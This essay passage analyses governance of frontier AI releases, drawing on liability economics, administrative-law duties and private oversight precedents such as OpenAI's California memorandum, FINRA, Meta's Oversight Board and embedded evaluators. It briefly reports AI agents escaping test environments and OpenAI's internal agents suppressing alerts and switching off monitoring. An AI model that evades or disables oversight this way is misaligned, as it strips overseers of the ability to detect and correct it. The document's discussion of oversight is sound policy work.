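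The table compares the mission boards with these overseers. The entries on lawsuits concern the overseer's own conduct, except those for the state laws, which concern breaches by companies.

| Body | What it can demand | Must it publish reasons? | Does it hear the public? | Who can sue? | What can outsiders read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nothing, companies volunteer | No | No duty | Probably nobody | What it chooses to publish, FOIA with broad exemptions |
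| June 2026 review | Nothing, formally | No | No | Probably nobody | The order, but not the framework or benchmark |
| Commerce export controls | A licence for covered exports | No | No duty | Those affected, on narrow grounds | Little, most licensing records are exempt |
| Accord's auditors and board committees | What each company allows | No | No | Nobody under the accord | What companies choose to publish |
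| California and New York laws | Published frameworks, incident reports | Companies must, about their models | California takes incident reports from the public | Attorneys general | Company disclosures and yearly summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Also safety audits | No release decision to explain | No release decision to comment on | No release decision to challenge | Companies' published safety plans |
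| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, withdrawal from the market | Must give them to the company | Yes, on the code of practice | The company, few others | Documents on request, subject to Article 78 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Briefings, a halt to a release | No | No | Attorneys general, few others | Yearly tax return |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No release power, elects directors | No | No | The company, long-term stockholders | No filings of its own |

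## Which duties matter most when the harm could not be undone?

Few of the bodies that now oversee AI can stop a release, so the main deterrent to carelessness is the threat of later consequences, such as a lawsuit or a fine. This works fairly well for ordinary products. A company that expects to pay for the injuries its ladders cause has a good reason to test them. The threat is much weaker when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, and it disappears if nobody would survive to enforce it.

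### More than the company is worth

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) argued that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. He also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

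A negligence rule can more easily make a utility run its plant safely than stop it from building one. Under this rule, people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. Even a utility that couldn't pay for a whole accident may therefore take proper care, because doing so frees it from liability. But the rule doesn't discourage activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. An AI developer that had installed the best available safeguards, for example, might owe nothing for releasing a model it should have held back.

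One remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes the company pay premiums for losses it could never cover itself. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, being insured may make the company less careful. Another remedy is requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile.

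Neither remedy goes far enough for the worst AI accidents. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thought a sudden liability of that size might bankrupt several AI start-ups. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but its offering price later valued it at 25 times as much, so it could probably find $20 billion today. It could not find $10 trillion, and all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion. Nuclear law deals with this problem by capping what the industry must pay, but as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, the cap does not limit the harm.

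Lawsuits are still useful alongside safety rules. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. An AI developer usually knows more about its model than any official, which favours lawsuits. But the developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of an engineered epidemic might never trace it to a model. Both problems favour rules that apply beforehand. Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using lawsuits and rules together is generally better than relying on either alone.

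### One release, with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented, though the company's value is close to Anthropic's at its offering price. Releasing a model early would earn the company $40 billion and be worth $60 billion to society, including the company. The release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm.

Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is more than the release is worth. The company can't lose more than its value of $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. It releases the model, expecting a net gain of $25 billion, while society expects a net loss of $40 billion.

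The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, in billions of dollars.

| Chance of the harm | Society's expected result | Company's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 − 10 = +50 | 40 − 1.5 = +38.5 |
| 0.6% | 60 − 60 = 0 | 40 − 9 = +31 |
| 1% | 60 − 100 = −40 | 40 − 15 = +25 |
| 3% | 60 − 300 = −240 | 40 − 45 = −5 |

Society gains from the release only if the chance of harm is below 0.6%, but the company gains until the chance reaches about 2.7%. Between those two points, a company that understands the risk perfectly and considers only its own finances will release a model it should hold back. Making every release harder is not a solution, because if the true chance is 0.1%, release is right and a regulator that blocked it would cost society $50 billion.

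The estimate of $15 billion is probably too high. Much of a technology company's value lies in future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any victim collected compensation. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out executives' fear of prison, disgrace and the deaths of their own families. It also converts deaths into dollars. Someone who thinks human extinction is worse than any sum of money will want a threshold far below 0.6%.

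Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts could correct AI companies' incentives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Weil accepts that ordinary compensation can't do this for the worst cases. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been possible, so that companies would pay for catastrophic risk in advance.

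Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $1 billion of harm. To make the company hold back, punitive damages would have to add more than $25 billion to its expected costs, which means the court would have to award over $250 billion for that accident. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the constitutional problem and adds that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find. Weil himself wrote for LawAI, a legal research group, that liability does not handle uninsurable risks well if warning accidents are unlikely.

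### Which duty changes which figure

Conflict-of-interest rules address the incentive created by the $40 billion private gain. A director who owned 1% of the company would gain $400 million from the release, against an expected loss of at most $150 million. A trustee with no shares would have neither of these at stake, and could compare the $60 billion that society would gain with the $100 billion it would expect to lose. The rules don't guarantee that the trustee will make this comparison or get it right.

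Duties to give reasons and open records help a board get the probability of harm right. Suppose the company's testers estimate the chance of harm at 1%, but its managers tell the board it is 0.1%. Even a conscientious board whose members owned no shares would approve the release. If the managers had to write down the estimate and the evidence for it, and somebody outside management could read the test results, there would be a fair chance of discovering the mistake.

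Hearing from the public can also correct the estimated probability of harm. It can correct the estimated benefits too, since hospitals may know better than a developer what its model would do for their patients. Judicial review lets a court, rather than the agency, make the final ruling on whether the agency's decision was lawful and reasoned. This helps only if the law requires the agency to count losses to society as well as to the company.

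The company also has little reason to find out the probability. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and a three-month test would show which. Without the test, society should release the model, because the average gain is $5 billion. With the test, society could release the model only if the probability was 0.1%, and the average gain would be $25 billion. Society should therefore be willing to give up as much as $20 billion for the test, including the cost of the delay. The test is worth nothing to the company, because it would release the model whatever the result.

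The risk of harm that could not be undone is a good reason to require a developer to test for certain dangers and explain the results before release. A right to see the developer's records is of little use if the developer never ran the tests.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

A real developer may have no sound basis for choosing between 1%, 0.1% and 5%. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risks with known odds. Adrian Vermeule argued in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2017) that courts cannot sensibly demand complete reasons from an agency in this position.

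Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, uses a desert lizard as his main example. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether it was a threatened species, but scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its numbers from droppings, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable figures. The Secretary found that the population was still viable, and a federal appeals court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule objected that the opposite finding would have had no better evidence. The statute required the Secretary to decide, but there was no good reason to choose one finding over the other. Vermeule thinks courts should accept such decisions, and that an agency might even flip a coin.

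Vermeule also denies that an uncertain agency must assume the worst. In a standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a rational person may consider the best case, the worst case or any weighted combination of the two. In the example, the best case is a gain of $60 billion and the worst is a loss of $9,940 billion, which is the harm minus the benefit. When the possible harm is this large, the choice of weight can settle the decision. The agency should refuse the release if it gives the worst case a weight of 1%, but approve it if the weight is 0.1%. Vermeule would let the agency choose the weight unless Congress or the President had set it.

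Another of Vermeule's cases is closer to the danger from AI. The Department of Energy wanted to build a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Livermore, California, on the same site as nuclear weapons research. It assessed the risk of a terrorist attack using an army model of accidental releases. Opponents argued that a model of accidents could not predict a deliberate attack, but the court let the department rely on its own experts. Vermeule approved, partly because terrorists might respond to the assessment. A low estimate could encourage them if they took it to mean the site was poorly guarded, or discourage them if they took it to mean an attack would achieve little. Predicting how strangers will use an AI model involves similar guesswork.

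*Thin Rationality Review*, which Vermeule wrote with Jacob Gersen, adds that agencies always work with limited time, information and money, so courts should not judge them by what would be rational under ideal conditions. This is a useful warning against courts requiring agencies to write lengthy further analysis of questions nobody can answer.

Vermeule would still let courts look for signs that an agency is using uncertainty as a pretext, and require cheap research that would reduce the uncertainty. He agreed with a ruling that the National Park Service had to study the effects of extra cruise ships in Alaska's Glacier Bay, because the record showed that inexpensive studies could answer important questions. He also accepts that waiting for information becomes more valuable as a decision becomes harder to reverse.

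These concessions matter a great deal when deciding whether to release an AI model. The Secretary had to decide about the lizard, but Congress could let a licensing agency answer "not yet". The agency can reverse a refusal next month, but it can't recall a model that people have copied or undo an epidemic. Vermeule's best reply is that either choice could lead to catastrophe. If the model might help researchers stop a natural epidemic, people could die while the agency waits, and that harm is irreversible too. This argument is serious against a permanent ban but weaker against a three-month delay for testing.

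His argument is less convincing where a court asks for something the agency can study. He criticised the 2012 ruling on spent nuclear fuel for suggesting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must examine both the probability and the consequences of a harm. He is surely right that nobody can give reliable odds for events many thousands of years away. But the court also wanted to know how bad a fire in a storage pool would be, and engineers can study that without knowing how likely a fire is.

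A narrower duty to give reasons survives Vermeule's criticism. An agency can state what it knows, which affordable tests it ran or skipped, and the limits of its evidence. It can also say how much weight it gave the worst case, even if it can't prove that the weight was correct. Congress could then decide whether the agency was too bold, which it can't do if the agency presents a guess as a calculation.

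### Five duties, four tests

The table rates the five duties, as American law generally applies them to agencies, on four tests: whether the duty acts before the harm, whether it exposes a mistaken probability estimate, whether it can stop the decision, and how much of a burden it imposes through delay and disclosure. The duties appear in order of their likely value for a single release that could cause irreversible harm.

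| Duty | Does it act before the harm? | Does it expose a mistaken probability? | Can it stop the decision? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Yes, if due before release | Often, if an expert reads them | No | Days of work, some sensitive details |
| Keep out those who gain | Yes | No, but it removes one cause of bias | No, but it changes who decides | Little delay, fewer available experts |
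| Answer in court | Only if the court acts before release | Sometimes, but judges defer on predictions | Yes | Months or years, sealed evidence |
| Hear the public | Yes | Sometimes, if outsiders can see the tests | No | Weeks or months, some test methods |
| Open records | Seldom, because answers come late | Yes, if the test results come out | No | Little delay, possible help to attackers |

The duty to give reasons matters most because it takes little effort and the other duties depend on it. A judge needs stated reasons to review, and outside experts can criticise an estimate only if somebody has written it down. The main weakness of this duty is that a decision-maker can give bad reasons and go ahead anyway.

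The rules on conflicts of interest come next. They take effect before anyone looks at the evidence, and they don't require disclosing dangerous information. But they make it harder to recruit people who understand the models, and an independent person can still be wrong.

Judicial review ranks third, even though it is the only one of the five that can stop a decision, because few people threatened by a catastrophe could prove standing and a court might not act before the release. Judges also defer most on the kind of forecast that matters most here. Some of the benefit of reason-giving comes from review, though, since agencies write fuller reasons when they expect someone to sue. Review might belong at the top if a court could quickly suspend a release at the request of a qualified challenger.

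Public comment would rank higher for general release criteria than it does for one model. A licensing hearing where objectors can question the testers would also rank higher than written comments.

Freedom of information comes last because requests are slow and the exemptions cover much of what an outsider would need. Letting a few qualified outsiders read the company's test results before the decision would be at least as valuable as written reasons. They could check the reasons against the evidence without having to publish anything that helped an attacker.

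### The case for a different order

One argument for putting access to risk information first is that every other protection depends on it. A trustee, a judge or a voter can't respond to a danger that only the company knows about. Information also helps where there is no regulator, because customers can refuse a model, insurers can raise their prices and legislators can change the law. Access improves safety rules, too, by giving officials some of the knowledge that Shavell thought they lacked. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the public may be missing much of this information.

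But information has to reach someone who can act on it. In the example, the company releases the model even though it knows the chance of harm is 1%. Telling the public might shame the company into waiting, or might only inform people of the risk without stopping the release. Some of the information would also help an attacker, but that is no reason to withhold it from a small group of inspectors.

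Others would give priority to an independent power to halt a release. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, makes part of this case in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a Dispatch article about a California bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by licensed private bodies. He objects that such bodies act mostly after a model is in use and have no power to stop a reckless developer. He adds that people who expect their product to transform the world may not worry about a lawsuit years later. If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit might not deter even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused, and only the state could step in beforehand.

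Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* also calls for binding power, but would give it to a body independent of both companies and governments. Its author was a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual cases bind Meta but whose broader recommendations do not. The essay proposes overseers who are not chosen by the company and can act before harm occurs.

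The argument for a halting power is very strong, because none of the duties can prevent anything if nobody can say no. But its value depends on what its holder knows. In the earlier case, where the chance of harm is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, a body that blocked every such model would leave society $5 billion worse off per model, on average, than one that approved them all, while a body that could tell the two kinds apart would leave it $20 billion better off. Regulators must also be willing to use the power. Nuclear officials drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant, then let it keep running.

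The argument for putting conflicts of interest first is that a decision-maker who wants a particular answer will misuse every other safeguard, by ordering fewer tests, interpreting them favourably and writing persuasive reasons. Trout offers some support. He expected to find that AI companies' inability to pay was the main flaw in their incentives, but decided that other pressures mattered at least as much. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence.

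His answer is a plausible guess about two men's characters. It also shows that an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule does nothing about the desire to beat a rival. A stronger rule would exclude people who had committed themselves to winning the race, but that might exclude most of those who know how to build the models.

The remaining alternative is to limit the risk itself and worry less about procedure. A legislature could forbid the release of any model unless its chance of causing a $10 trillion harm is below 0.6%, and hire enough competent scientists to enforce the limit. The company's desire to release would then matter much less, and the regulator would not have to decide each time how cautious to be. Vermeule's argument allows this, because he accepts that legislators can tell agencies how pessimistic to be. There is a precedent in nuclear regulation. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory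 Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe would improve on a bare duty to explain, since an agency can explain a reckless decision. But somebody still has to estimate that probability, and a developer facing a limit of 0.6% has an incentive to report 0.5%. Reactor engineers can use records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for the misuse of new AI models. A limit on something testers can measure, such as how much a model improves an amateur's success at a dangerous laboratory task, would be easier to enforce. Choosing that measure and checking the results would require outside experts, written reasons and people with no stake in the answer.

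### Where the order depends on judgment

Which duties matter most depends on the kind of failure one expects. If companies usually know the risk and release anyway, conflict-of-interest rules and the power to halt a release matter most. If they usually underestimate the risk, duties to give reasons and provide access matter more. The evidence doesn't settle which failure is more common, and the two are hard to tell apart because a company that gains from release has little reason to look for evidence against it.

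The ranking also depends on the danger. Public access should rank much higher than fifth when the information would do little to help an attacker, as with counts of how often a company's agents escaped from their test environments.

Deciding how long to delay a release is partly a moral question. The decision-maker has a duty both to patients who might die before a useful model is released and to people whom the model might help to kill. Calculating expected lives gives both groups' interests equal weight, but many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they would accept a longer delay.

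Finally, an official with the power to halt the release of a dangerous model can abuse it by stopping a safe one because its developer has displeased the President. Someone who fears this abuse more than a careless company might rank judicial review first, since it is the only one of the five duties that lets the developer challenge the refusal.

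## Can private boards be put under the same duties?

A mission board could owe duties of this kind without becoming a government agency. Governments have imposed them on private bodies through settlements, grant conditions, statutes and court rulings, and a few companies have accepted some voluntarily. OpenAI's Foundation already owes several under its 2025 settlement with California.

### What OpenAI promised California

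In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

The terms on the Safety and Security Committee are the most valuable. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety decisions, and must send Bonta a copy. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and see the meeting papers. However, the memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a Foundation board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when the settlement took effect.

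Several terms deal with conflicts of interest. One requires a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment met it. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission from the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

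Most of the information goes to the attorney general. Senior company officials must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these changes. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

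The company reports to the public at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The memorandum does not require the SSC to publish its reasons or votes, or to hear from anyone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and only California and OpenAI are parties. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but a future attorney general could give it.

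If the SSC approved the model in the release example, Bonta's office might not discuss the decision until its next quarterly meeting. OpenAI doesn't have to give notice before releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic, though it must give three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Texas.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had campaigned against the first restructuring plan, called the deal a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to the charity's mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It noted that other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. It also worried that the SSC could be biased towards speed by a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition wanted the attorneys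 general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the SSC had considered only the mission. This would be close to the rule in *Chenery*, but with an attorney general reading the record instead of a judge.

A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It was harsher on safety, partly because OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Contrary to one of its complaints, the memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. The company must give the Foundation whatever staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore probably get full-time investigators through the Foundation's board, but nobody can make the board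 ask for them.

OpenAI can fairly say it appointed the extra director on time and California had asked for only one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when its models misbehave. It has also asked California's governor for stronger state rules, including independent audits. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if power over AI is widely distributed. If they are right, a committee that holds back a model may also do harm.

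The lawsuit California filed in November suggests that the memorandum gives the state limited help. The memorandum entitled Attorney General Bonta's office to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet the office resorted to subpoenas and says it still did not get details of every incident. The unfair competition and public nuisance laws cited in the complaint would also apply to a company that had never signed an agreement.

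### Conditions on research money

Any university, private or public, that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together in a laboratory) must have a biosafety committee. The committee has to review all such research at the university, including projects that other funders pay for.

NIH's guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, and at least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the university. Members can't review projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The university must give the minutes to anyone who asks, and it must send NIH any public comments on the committee's actions, along with the committee's response. The guidelines encourage open meetings but do not require them.

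Since 1 June 2025, universities have also had to post approved minutes online. This matters because outsiders previously had to know which committee to ask. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested minutes from several hundred committees and reported that many showed little sign of serious review. Three years later its requests to Texas A&M University revealed that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and that the university had not reported the infection. Federal officials suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens, and it later paid $1 million. Texas A&M is a public university subject to the state's records law, whereas a private university could have withheld everything except the minutes and certain papers it had exchanged with funders.

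NIH enforces the guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, which it can withdraw from a whole university. That penalty is so severe that NIH is probably reluctant to impose it for a minor breach, such as filing meeting minutes late. Neighbours can complain, but the guidelines give them no right to sue.

The leading AI companies don't depend on research grants, but they sell to the government. A federal contract could require a company's safety committee to include outside members and publish its minutes. But a company could refuse such a contract, and officials might use the same bargaining power for other purposes. In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the law professor Daugirdas recounts how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the department objected to limits the company had placed on the use of its models. The department used its power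 as a customer to punish the company for those limits.

### Stockbrokers and the SEC

Congress has gone much further with stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that writes rules for brokerage firms and punishes those that break them. To adopt a new rule, it files a draft and an explanation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes both for comment. The rule normally can't take effect until the SEC finds it consistent with the securities laws. Some minor rules take effect immediately, though the SEC can suspend them.

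FINRA must also give a broker specific charges, a chance to respond and written reasons for any penalty. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. FINRA therefore gives reasons, hears the public and answers in court much as an agency does. Its bylaws require more public members than industry members on its board. But the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does not apply to FINRA itself, only to the papers it sends the SEC.

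Appeals mostly protect brokers. A customer who thinks FINRA should have expelled a dishonest firm can't appeal FINRA's decision not to act, just as courts usually won't review an agency's failure to enforce the law. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion.

The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give private bodies. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that letting FINRA expel a firm immediately, without government review, probably gave a private organisation too much power. A similar body for AI would therefore need a government agency overseeing it.

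FINRA is a better model for an industry-wide body than for a mission board, because it supervises thousands of firms and isn't part of any of them. A private organisation could write the tests that every dangerous model must pass, and a federal agency could take comments on them and hear appeals. A simpler statute might be enough for the SSC. It could require a committee with power over releases to publish its reasons, and let an attorney general sue if the committee didn't. Illinois already requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, so a state duty on their committees would not be a large change.

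### A London takeover panel

In 1986 rival bidders were trying to buy McCorquodale, a British printing company. One of them, Datafin, complained to the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers that a competitor had broken the City of London's takeover code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin asked a court to review that decision.

The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers was an unincorporated association with no statutory powers. But the government had built its own regulation of the markets around the Panel, and a firm that ignored the Panel's rulings could be shut out of those markets. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel because it performed a public function. Datafin still lost because the Panel had done nothing unlawful.

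Under *Datafin*, a private body may have to act fairly, rationally and without bias, and sometimes give reasons, but it does not have to open its records. The court also expected judges to let the Takeover Panel's rulings stand while a bid was under way and to correct any legal mistake afterwards. This is sensible for a takeover, where traders need to know quickly what they can do, but a judgment that the release of a dangerous model had been unlawful would come too late to prevent it.

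English courts have kept the principle fairly narrow. In 1993 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's decision to disqualify one of the Aga Khan's racehorses, mainly because the club's power over him came from an agreement he had accepted. The SSC gets its power from the internal arrangements of one corporate group, so an English judge would probably refuse to review its decisions too. *Datafin* might apply if several companies set up a joint release panel and the government came to rely on it.

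American law is narrower still, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, and it binds a private body only if the body's conduct counts as "state action". In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court found no state action when a private school dismissed several employees, even though at least 90% of its budget came from public funds. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it ruled five to four that a nonprofit running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor, because running them had not traditionally been a job for government alone. Deciding when to release software has not traditionally been a job for government alone either.

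Courts sometimes treat a private body as a state actor, bound by the Constitution. In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), the Supreme Court did so with a private sports association because it was so entangled with public schools, which made up most of its members. But even if a court treated a mission board the same way, the ruling would help the wrong people. Constitutional rights to a fair procedure would help a developer whose model the board had stopped, but would do little for an Oakland resident who feared the model.

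### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2019 to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. The board comes closer to copying an agency's procedures than any other private body that companies have set up to oversee themselves. It takes public comments, publishes its decisions with reasons, and can bind Meta on individual posts.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or part. Yoshino and Lemos are both Board members, and the figure doesn't show whether Meta rejected the most burdensome recommendations.

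In its largest case, in 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not make it indefinite, and gave it six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The ruling resembled a court sending a decision back to an agency, except that the Board could not compel evidence. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, a refusal the Board disclosed in its decision.

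The Board has less influence over Meta's general policies. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful conduct. In April, when the changes were already in force, the Board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and outside its regular procedure.

Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it, according to an essay in Just Security. The essay says this has not compromised the Board's independence, but calls for an industry-wide fund to replace the arrangement. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. They contrast this with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's one-year terms and what they call its "near-total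 opacity".

A wrong decision about a post is usually reversible, which makes the Board's job much easier than the SSC's. Still, Meta's experience shows that a company can let outsiders publish unwelcome reasons without obvious commercial harm. There is little evidence for any stronger conclusion, because Meta can still change the rules the Board applies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These promises could let a few qualified outsiders see the tests before a release.

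Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

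Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also working with the company. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says its role looks a lot like contract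 work. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to particular projects falls short of Altman's pledge.

They have plenty to examine. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

There has been disagreement over whether the evaluators can publish their findings. Amodei had said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

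Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over a whole report, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Apollo's terms are more precise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had never worked. If OpenAI would not confirm this and Apollo could not prove it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to provide confirmation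 and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

This is still better than some earlier arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The new reports could also help the SSC by giving its members an account of the company's models that management did not write. But the pledges concern access and publication, and give evaluators no power to delay a release. Before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carried little weight in companies' decisions.

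The table shows which duties each route carries over.

| Route | Reasons | Public hearing | Court | Records | Conflicts of interest | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | Yearly progress report only | No | Attorney general only | Information for the attorney general | Two Foundation-only directors, training | California's attorney general |
| Biosafety committees | Minutes, not full reasons | Community members, comments sent to NIH | No | Minutes online | No review of one's own projects | NIH, through funding |
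| FINRA | Yes | Yes, on most rules | Yes, after the SEC | Filings with the SEC | More public than industry board members | The SEC |
| *Datafin* | Sometimes | Usually only those directly affected | Yes | No | Common-law rule against bias | English courts |
| Oversight Board | Yes | Yes | No | Published decisions | Members choose successors, Meta funds the trust | Mostly publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | In their own reports | No | No | Reports, with redactions | Anthropic bars share ownership | Mostly the parties to each contract |

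### Public norms for private bodies

Jody Freeman, an American administrative lawyer, gave the best-known argument for this kind of borrowing in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003). She argued that when governments handed prisons or welfare services to contractors, duties of fairness and openness could spread to the contractors rather than disappear, as many lawyers feared. A government can make contractors accept these duties as a condition of the work, through the contract or through regulation. Freeman called this process "publicization".

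Her argument depends on the government having something the private body wants. Bonta had that leverage in October 2025, because OpenAI needed him not to oppose its restructuring. He gave it up when he signed the agreement, and any new demand would need new leverage. He never had comparable leverage over Anthropic.

In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart observed that international and private bodies whose rules affect people in many countries were also adopting familiar duties, such as consulting, giving reasons and allowing some form of review, although no single state's administrative law covered them. They included private standard-setters in this "global administrative law". AI companies resemble these bodies in one respect, because a release in San Francisco can harm people in Lagos who have no vote in California.

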